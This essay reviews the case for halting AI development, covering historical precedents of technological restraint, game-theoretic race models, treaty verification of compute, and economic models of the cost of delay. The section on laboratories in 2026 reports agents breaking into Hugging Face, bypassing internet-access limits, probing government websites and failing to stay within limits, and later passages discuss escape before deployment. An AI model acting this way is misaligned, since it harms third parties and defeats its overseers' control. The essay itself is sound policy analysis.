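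In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He expected it to make him famous. Ethics committees were supposed to prevent such experiments, but Chinese investigators said he had forged his ethical approval. A journalist who had found his trial registration made the experiment public before He did. A court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made the practice a crime.

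The restraint therefore failed once but did not collapse. A third edited child was born in 2019, and nobody is known to have repeated the experiment since. One reason may be that couples can usually avoid passing on an inherited disease by screening their embryos, so few need editing. Interest has continued, though, and American start-ups were raising money for embryo-editing research by 2025.

The newest case concerns "mirror life", which nobody has yet made. Many of the molecules of life could come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but all known organisms use the same set. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror life themselves, warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium, built from the opposite set, might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They thought mirror life was at least a decade away and asked researchers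 not to build it and funders not to pay for it.

Joy wanted people to give up dangerous knowledge at this stage, before any product or industry depended on it. Researchers would lose little by giving up mirror cells, because chemists can make mirror-image molecules for drugs without making a living cell. No inspectors check compliance, and scientists still disagree about which steps towards a mirror cell they should avoid. After two years, the case mainly shows that researchers will sometimes propose to stop their own work.

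### What the lists of cases can show

Maas has collected about 160 possible examples of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt, and says many need much more investigation. The examples include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. AI Impacts has a shorter list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, and researchers have investigated three of its cases: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate), and medical trials that infect volunteers on purpose.

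Such lists cannot show how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which people gave up a valuable technology out of concern for others, so it leaves out cases in which people had the same concern and went ahead. Maas worries about the opposite bias, that people remember the weapons states built but overlook the unbuilt ones or assume afterwards that they could never have worked.

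Sometimes they are right to assume this. Maas's list includes nuclear-powered aircraft and French hovertrains, which may simply have been poor investments. He suggests that electric cars lost ground in the early 1900s because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but bad batteries would also explain this. What belongs on such a list also depends on when someone compiles it. In October 2018, a month before the birth of gene-edited babies was announced, restraint on embryo editing would have looked like an unbroken success.

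The three cases that AI Impacts investigated are more informative. Cooling the planet might cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits a thousand times as large, yet campaigners and climate scientists have prevented even small experiments. Regulators also have a reason to refuse permission, since people blame them for accidents but not for missed benefits. A halt can also reinforce itself. As countries built fewer reactors, engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply, so nuclear power stayed expensive and fewer people wanted it. This is evidence against the completion conjecture, at least over a few decades, because reactors did not become easier to build as other technologies advanced.

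The review's main doubt is whether the developers who held back had much to gain by going ahead. Faster vaccine trials might have saved thousands of lives during the Covid pandemic, but it is not clear that Pfizer would have earned more from them. A firm shows little restraint when it gives up a benefit that would have gone to the public. AI companies expect to keep a large share of the value they create, and Maas adds that AI earns money at each stage of its development, whereas many abandoned projects would have paid only at the end, if at all. The historical record therefore refutes the claim that nobody can ever stop a useful technology, but AI lacks several features that made stopping easier in the past.

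### When stopping is in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues question whether carrying on is always the better choice. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states *C*, whoever causes it. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the winner paused, there is none. A state's expected payoff is:

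(chance of winning) × (own safety − own risk × *C*) + (chance of losing) × (rival's safety × (1 − *W*) − rival's risk × *C*)

Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so *W* is 1. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82 per cent of the time at the low level of technological uncertainty used in Roussel and colleagues' first example. If *C* is 4, the racing state's payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 4), or about 0.20. The table gives one state's payoff in each situation for three values of *C*, calculated from the formula.

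| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both states would be better off if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a halt have in mind. When *C* is 4, a state does best by doing whatever its rival does, so it will pause if it trusts the rival to pause. When *C* is 10, it should pause even if the rival races. The best strategy changes when *C* is about 1.6 and again when it is about 8.9.

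A state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader has reason to pause, even alone, once *C* passes about 1.4. Its rival will keep racing against a paused leader until *C* reaches about 3.6, because the pause gives it a chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues call *C* the crucial variable, but the 15 per cent risk matters as much. They assume that a state gains speed only in proportion to the risk it takes. If racing instead brought the same speed at a risk of 1 per cent, *C* would have to reach about 38 before two equal states had reason to keep a joint pause, and about 170 before either would stop alone. A government that trusts its engineers to keep the risk that low will therefore race unless it thinks a catastrophe would be dozens of times as bad as winning would be good.

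The "pause" in the model also differs from a prohibition, under which nobody wins. After a joint pause, one of the two states still wins, safely, and each gets 0.50 because it has an even chance of winning. If governments valued a world without superintelligence at only 0.20, the first change would come at about 4 instead of 1.6.

The model does show that the incentive to defect depends on what governments believe and is not fixed by the technology. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, and cite opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. President Trump's promise to "only encourage superintelligence" suggests that *C* is low in Washington.

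### Would China catch up, and would it sign?

A country that stopped alone would not lose its lead immediately. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up with the United States. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and takes twelve months to catch up. At first, the follower makes about four-fifths of its progress by picking up the leader's discoveries, but it runs out of these as the gap closes. The lead and the catch-up time come from a published scenario rather than from measurements, so the twelve months are an assumption that the model explains, not a forecast. A catch-up time of twelve months would allow one country a short pause but not a long one.

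Gan then supposes that both countries pause and either could cheat. He assigns a payoff of 2.5 to keeping the agreement, 3.2 to cheating successfully, and 1.0 to an open race, which follows if the cheat is caught in time. A government weighing these payoffs will comply if it expects inspectors to catch it at least about 32 per cent of the time, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. Inspection can therefore deter such a government without being close to perfect. At that detection rate, however, a reckless government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

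The deterrent weakens with time because chips keep improving and accumulating during the pause. A cheat who would have needed twelve months to catch up at the start needs fewer than six after two years, so inspectors have to find violations sooner, which costs more. With Gan's figures, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would stay worthwhile for nearly 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would join. The payoffs are invented, so the dates mean little, but the reason for the decline does not depend on them. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would slow the decline because it also bans research into more efficient AI chips.

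People usually fear that China would sign a joint pause on AI development and then cheat, but it might equally refuse to sign. The pause would freeze the American lead, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the view that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's advantage. The United States would probably have to offer something in return, such as access to safe AI systems, and an American president who believed the country was winning would be reluctant to do so.

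### What inspectors would have to find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of verifying an AI agreement into watching the data centres that countries declare, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones.

Inspectors could watch declared data centres with cameras, measure their power use and rerun samples of their computations. If doubts remained, they could have the chips switched off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as possible today, but cites auditors who say that the highest levels of assurance, designed to detect active deception, are not yet feasible. New chips are easier to track than most goods because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them.

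Hidden chips are the hardest part of enforcing a halt. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about ten megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. Smaller sites are harder to spot, because the cooling plant for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could trace many of the rest, but that would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

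Given these figures, the draft treaty's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations could be hard to enforce. At half speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass that limit in a little over three weeks, and the 100 in the container in under eight months. Satellites cannot be relied on to find either site, so governments would have to depend on sales records, spies and employees willing to talk, like Pasechnik, who did more than any satellite to expose the Soviet weapons programme.

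A halt also becomes harder to enforce over time as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three to sixty each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. A lasting halt would therefore have to restrict research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, from whistleblowers and search warrants to reviews of training code, but says that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests tracking where AI researchers are and monitoring their computers. This would be much narrower than the universal surveillance Bostrom imagined, but it would apply to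 people who had committed no crime.

Barnett, who works at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that governments should prepare now even if they don't yet want a halt. Training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, but running it takes only a few, and a copy fits on an ordinary disk drive. Nobody knows how to prove that the owner of a dangerous model has deleted every copy. He recommends registering chips and keeping their manufacture concentrated, which would cost relatively little.

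He cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Missiles are easier to count than chips, and both sides already had enough to destroy each other, so a few hidden ones would have changed little. But START shows that hostile governments will accept intrusive inspections when they fear the alternative more. Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections for AI today.

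### What the laboratories did in 2026

The incentive to defect has tested AI companies' own commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to continue developing more powerful models without adequate safeguards. Transformer, an AI policy publication, titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

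In July some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and in August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, adds that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days after that run started, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. OpenAI chose when to end the pause, with no outside judge.

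On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round the limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press connected the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October because the model did not reliably stay within its limits.

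OpenAI's rivals did not wait. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 on 30 September. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and had announced no restart by early October.

These pauses show that a company can stop profitable work at short notice, even in the middle of a race. They are weaker evidence that companies would stop because of a danger that had not yet become evident, since in both cases OpenAI's own systems had already misbehaved. A company also has selfish reasons to stop when its agents are breaking into other people's computers. Anthropic's decision in February is better evidence about a long halt, because the company considered in advance what it would do if rivals continued, and decided that it would continue too.

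Hunt recalls in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would argue for a pause if other companies and countries followed. He is in the same position as a state in the middle column of the table, which pauses only if it trusts its rival to do the same. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether its training had really stopped in September. Altman has since said that OpenAI will match Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. If the evaluators can see which training runs are under way, each company could at least find out whether the other had kept its word.

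## What delay costs and what it buys

Even a halt that every country observed would have drawbacks. Butler's professor was willing to accept "infinite suffering" in order to give up machines. Opponents of a pause on AI say that people would die waiting for cures and that everyone else would be poorer. Some add that standing still is itself dangerous, in which case a pause might not even make people safer.

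### The case for carrying on

The American investor Marc Andreessen argues in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He lists stagnation and the precautionary principle among his enemies. He assumes that AI would have saved those people. The same standard would also condemn a developer whose model killed people whom a pause would have protected, so it does not show whether slowing AI or continuing would lead to fewer deaths.

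Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delaying superintelligence is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within some decades. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that the same could be said if nobody builds it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that could be fatal, but who isn't safe without it either.

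In his simplest calculation, the average person has 40 years left to live. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If risk is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy when (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, so people should accept any risk below about 97 per cent. If medicine added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

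Both limits come from comparing a launch now with no launch ever. That comparison suits a permanent ban like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, but someone who wants a pause would launch later, at a lower risk. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for AI accelerationism, which Haggstrom finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But when Bostrom posted the paper on a forum, he warned that deciding which timeline is best would require considering other important factors that he had not covered.

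Delay would also postpone growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, from the 2 per cent the United States has averaged over the past 150 years. At 10 per cent, incomes double in about seven years instead of 35. People who put off such growth for ten years would end the decade with less than half the income they could have had. The loss would matter most to the poor. However, Jones chose the 10 per cent figure to be deliberately optimistic about AI.

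### Whether standing still is safe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that halting technological development does not generally make people safer. Some technologies pose what they call state risk, a danger that persists for as long as the technology exists, whether or not anyone invents another. A world that stopped inventing would keep its nuclear weapons, and a war that is unlikely in any one year becomes almost certain over enough years. They also ask readers to imagine a disaster that returned the world to 1924. The yearly risk may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were reset enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

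Suppose people have to pass through a stage in which the risk of extinction is 0.5 per cent a year before they can make themselves safe. If the stage lasts forty years, they have about an 82 per cent chance of surviving it. If they develop twice as fast, it lasts twenty years and the chance rises to 90 per cent. If they stop halfway, the annual risk continues, so they have an even chance of surviving another 140 years and no chance of surviving for ever.

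This argument holds only if there is reason to expect that society will eventually become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that as people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Risk could therefore rise and then fall, as pollution has in some countries. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a society that grows rich enough to "pivot to safety" and so spends fewer years at risk. In an early draft of the theory, Aschenbrenner warned that even a short period of stagnation could do lasting harm to humanity's prospects. He also acknowledged that if risk grows quickly with the economy and research yields less and less, people may be unable to avoid a catastrophe however fast or slowly the economy grows.

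The argument applies to technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that encouraging vaccines and discouraging tools for engineering germs may well reduce risk more than changing the overall pace of technology. A ban on the largest AI training runs would leave most medicine and engineering alone, so it is closer to this selective policy than to stagnation. Someone who expects AI to speed up all other research would answer that the ban would slow that research too.

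Other dangers come from taking a new step rather than from the years spent afterwards. Suppose the future holds twenty experiments, each with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all twenty is about 82 per cent, however quickly people carry them out, and only making the experiments safer or leaving some out can improve it. Training a superintelligence would be a step of this kind. If hurrying makes each step more dangerous, faster growth increases this part of the risk, as explained in a passage from the paper's December 2025 version that is reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

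In that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". But a world that banned superintelligence could still grow at 2 per cent, which is positive. Their account of wealth and safety also depends on a government that tightens its rules as the danger grows. They say that faster development can increase risk if policy fails badly enough, and companies dropping their safety commitments to keep up with rivals may be an example of such failure.

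### A break-even for one year

One can compare the costs of delay and of haste by counting deaths. About 60 million people die each year, out of 8 billion. Suppose, very generously to AI, that superintelligence would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by *x* saves, on average, 8 billion × *x* of the people now alive. The two are equal when

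*x* = 60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075,

or 0.75 percentage points. A year's delay that lowers the risk from 10 to 9 per cent saves more present lives than it costs, but one that lowers it only to 9.5 per cent does not.

The same arithmetic limits how long a pause can be worthwhile, because a delay cannot remove more risk than there is. If the risk is 10 per cent, a pause of more than about thirteen years would lead to more deaths among people now alive than it could prevent. If the risk is 5 per cent, the limit is under seven years. Supporters of the draft treaty can justify a pause of decades for the sake of people now alive only if they expect a much higher risk or much smaller benefits from AI.

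The break-even figure moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed from a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death, and only present lives count | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent one death in ten | 0.075 points |
| Each person saved gains 10 years, and the average person alive has 40 left | 0.19 points |
| Extinction would also prevent 80 billion future lives | 0.07 points |
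| Waiting also brings a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction from other causes | 0.85 points |

The life-years figure is lower because most people who die in a given year are old, and curing the disease that would have killed them may not give them much longer. If AI stopped ageing altogether, the figure would return to 0.75, because old and young people would then have equally long lives ahead of them.

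If cures took twenty years to reach everybody, delaying them by a year would push back the whole process by a year. The extra deaths would be spread out, but they would still add up to the number the cures would prevent in one year once everybody had them. There would be fewer extra deaths if ordinary medicine would have found some of the cures in the meantime.

The result depends most on whether future people count. Counting 8 trillion of them would lower the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay to less than a thousandth of a percentage point, so almost any useful delay would be worthwhile. Someone who gives no weight to people who may never exist has no reason to accept that figure, so two people can disagree about a pause even if they agree on every fact about AI.

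### Jones's rule for when to stop

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how long a society should use an AI that makes people richer but might kill them all. Let *g* be the growth rate it brings and *d* the risk of extinction in each year of use. After *T* years, consumption per person is e^(*gT*) times its starting level, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−*dT*).

Another year of use increases consumption by a fraction *g*. It also brings a chance *d* of losing everything. If *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, the expected loss is *d* × *v*. The society should therefore continue while *d* × *v* is less than *g*, and stop when

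*v* = *g*/*d*.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and a typical person consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* starts at about 6. With *g* at 10 per cent and *d* at 1 per cent, the society should stop when *v* reaches 10. As people get richer, *v* rises, because extra consumption adds less to an already comfortable life, while dying still means losing all of it. How fast *v* rises depends on risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

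Under logarithmic utility, where risk aversion is 1, *v* rises by as much as the natural logarithm of consumption. For *v* to go from 6 to 10, the logarithm must rise by 4, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 per cent a year this takes 4 ÷ 0.10 = 40 years. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or about 67 per cent.

If risk aversion is 2, *v* = 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, and *v* reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57. At 10 per cent growth, consumption reaches that level in ln(1.57) ÷ 0.10, or about 4.5 years, and the chance of survival is about 96 per cent. Both results match Jones's published figures. A modest change in how people value extra wealth thus cuts the risk taken with human existence from one in three to one in 23.

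Changing *d* matters even more. At 2 per cent a year, *g*/*d* is 5, which is below 6, so the society should not use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says his two values for *d* are "completely made up". To use the model to choose between forty years of AI use and none, one would therefore need to know whether the yearly risk is 1 per cent or 2 per cent.

The forty years also depend on the simple model's assumptions and are not a forecast. In this model, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, *T* measures how intensively people use the AI, and survivors live at the resulting level for ever. Stopping gives up only further growth and carries no danger of its own. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to earlier work that treats stopping as safe, because existing technologies are not perfectly safe.

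### Why cures count for more than wealth

Jones's second model compares adopting AI, at a one-off risk of extinction, with never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking for each of three possible benefits.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
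|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When risk aversion is 2 or more, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. Infinite wealth is then barely better than fast growth, and neither justifies much risk of extinction. Longer life does not lose its value in this way, because extinction and disease both take years of life. When risk aversion is 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk of extinction from 4.9 to 29 per cent.

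Andreessen's argument about lives is therefore stronger than any argument about lost income, at least for people who are already well off. Jones notes that poorer people, who have more to gain from higher consumption, would reasonably accept more risk. A government that set one policy for the world would have to decide whose attitude to risk to follow.

Like Bostrom's 97 per cent, these limits do not imply that people should adopt AI today. Jones says it may be best to wait while safety research is still reducing the risk, and to make his calculation once research can reduce it no further. He also treats a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of one person in ten. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than the table allows.

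### Bostrom on delay in 2003 and 2026

Bostrom's first well-known paper on delay, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), concludes that safety matters far more than speed. It estimates how many people could exist if civilisation spread among the stars, and on that estimate every second of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1 per cent of the time available, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

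In the 2026 paper, Bostrom recommends far shorter delays because he counts only people who already exist, and they cannot wait ten million years. He calls this a person-affecting perspective and leaves the impersonal one, which includes everyone who might ever live, for future work. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, but quoting only one could make him sound like a campaigner for a pause or an opponent of one.

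In the 2026 paper's basic timing model, people die at a rate of *m*₀ a year before a successful launch and *m*₁ a year after it. Safety work gradually reduces the chance that a launch kills everyone. If that chance falls at a steady rate *r* and future years count as much as present ones, people live longest on average if they launch when it reaches

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*r* + *m*₀).

In this example, *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400, to match Bostrom's life expectancies, and the risk today is 50 per cent. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, people should wait just over nine years, until it is about 19 per cent. If the risk halves every year, they should wait just under four years, until it is about 3 per cent. If it falls by only a hundredth a year, they should launch at once, because they would die faster than the risk declined. Bostrom also finds that very fast and very slow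 safety progress both favour an early launch, and that progress between those extremes favours the longest waits.

The annual death rate of 1/40 is too high for a short delay. It implies that 200 million people die each year, more than three times the true number, because it applies equally to children and 90-year-olds. With the true death rate, people should wait considerably longer than nine years in the first example. The error shrinks over several decades, as the people now alive grow old.

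Bostrom adds that people who care less about distant years than near ones should usually wait longer, though this can reverse if life after a successful launch would be much better than life now. He also argues that old, sick and poor people have more reason to hurry than people who are young and comfortable. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that people who care only about their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be best for humanity, so giving them better safety methods may not always make the world safer.

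In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop a highly capable AI system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. He summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, researchers could examine the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use the results of safety tests to decide when to launch.

Bostrom's advice to pause late depends on the danger beginning at deployment. But the break-in at Hugging Face began during a test, and a more capable system might escape before anyone deploys it. If such an escape could be fatal, people would have to stop before building the system, and they would lose the rapid safety progress that makes a late pause attractive.

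### Waiting in order to learn

People may also delay a technology to find out whether it is dangerous before they depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some sectors that have switched may then be unable to switch back. For instance, schools might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harm pupils.

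In their example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. Each year without a disaster is slight evidence that the technology is safe, so by Bayes' rule the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. The best plan is to let the sectors with the least potential for harm adopt the technology first and the others follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8.

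Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when misused, so faster improvement increases the damage a mistake could do. Second, when a technology improves quickly, more of its value lies in the distant future, so delaying adoption by a few years loses little of the total. For technologies whose possible harm is small compared with their output, the first effect disappears and faster improvement favours faster adoption.

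In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because other people bear part of the damage. A government could tax its use or keep it out of the riskiest sectors until more is known. Acemoglu and Lensman admit that faster adoption could be best if regulators could prevent misuse directly.

The decades of delay in their example depend on assuming that half of the sectors could never switch back, that the harm would be one to five times a sector's output, and that people learn about the danger equally fast however little they use the technology. If people learn mainly through use, trying the technology in a few places would be better than waiting.

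Their model also concerns the adoption of a technology that keeps improving while cautious sectors wait to use it. The argument therefore supports a slow release of AI products much better than a halt to training. A slow release would offer little protection against a system that could escape from the laboratory. And if the first disaster were extinction, people would become less cautious during the safe years before it, and nobody would survive to learn from it.

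### Which numbers anyone has measured

The figures of 60 million deaths and 8 billion people are sound because statisticians count both. Economists estimate the value of a year of life from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. Jones's starting value of 6 is based on such evidence from Americans facing small personal risks, but he applies it to the death of everyone. Economists have also estimated risk aversion from ordinary choices, but nobody has observed the choices people make at 55 times today's consumption.

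The remaining inputs are guesses or assumptions, including the growth AI would bring, the share of deaths it would prevent, the risk of extinction, and the danger from other technologies during a pause. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 per cent by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts, to allow for disasters short of extinction. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is based on real death rates among the young, but it assumes that medicine can stop people from ageing.

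Measuring the known quantities more precisely would barely help. Doubling the number of annual deaths would only double the break-even figure, while serious people's estimates of the risk from AI range from near zero to near certainty. For a pause, the most important unknown is how much a year of safety research would reduce that risk.

### What a pause has to be used for

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. In its scenario, the strongest model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the rules allow without safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If each halving took 2.9 months with all the company's computing power, they would need just over 17 months.

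Gan supposes that development would take 18 months at full speed and that the company can take another 12 before a rival overtakes it, which gives it 30 months for safety and development together. If safety research were only half as productive as he assumes, the halvings alone would take more than 34 months, and the company could not be both safe enough and on time. He takes most of his figures from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research.

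If companies stopped building stronger models and used the spare chips to serve more customers, the pause would produce no safety research. The next model would be just as dangerous when work resumed, and existing models would still pose whatever danger they do now. The pause could still help if people outside the companies used the time, for example to write rules, as biologists did before Asilomar. Otherwise, it would delay the benefits of AI without reducing the danger.

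Gan's alternative is to put all the computing power into safety first and develop stronger models afterwards. In his scenario, the company's computing power quadruples in a year, so if it starts developing stronger models a year late, it can keep to its original pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use many of the rest for safety. In one version of this plan, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services.

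The plan works only if the company keeps to the original pace when it resumes. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance explosively afterwards, leaving people less time to adapt than if there had been no pause. The extra computing power that Gan would use for safety could just as easily be used to make models suddenly much more capable, so an agreement to pause would also have to limit how fast companies could develop new models after the pause.
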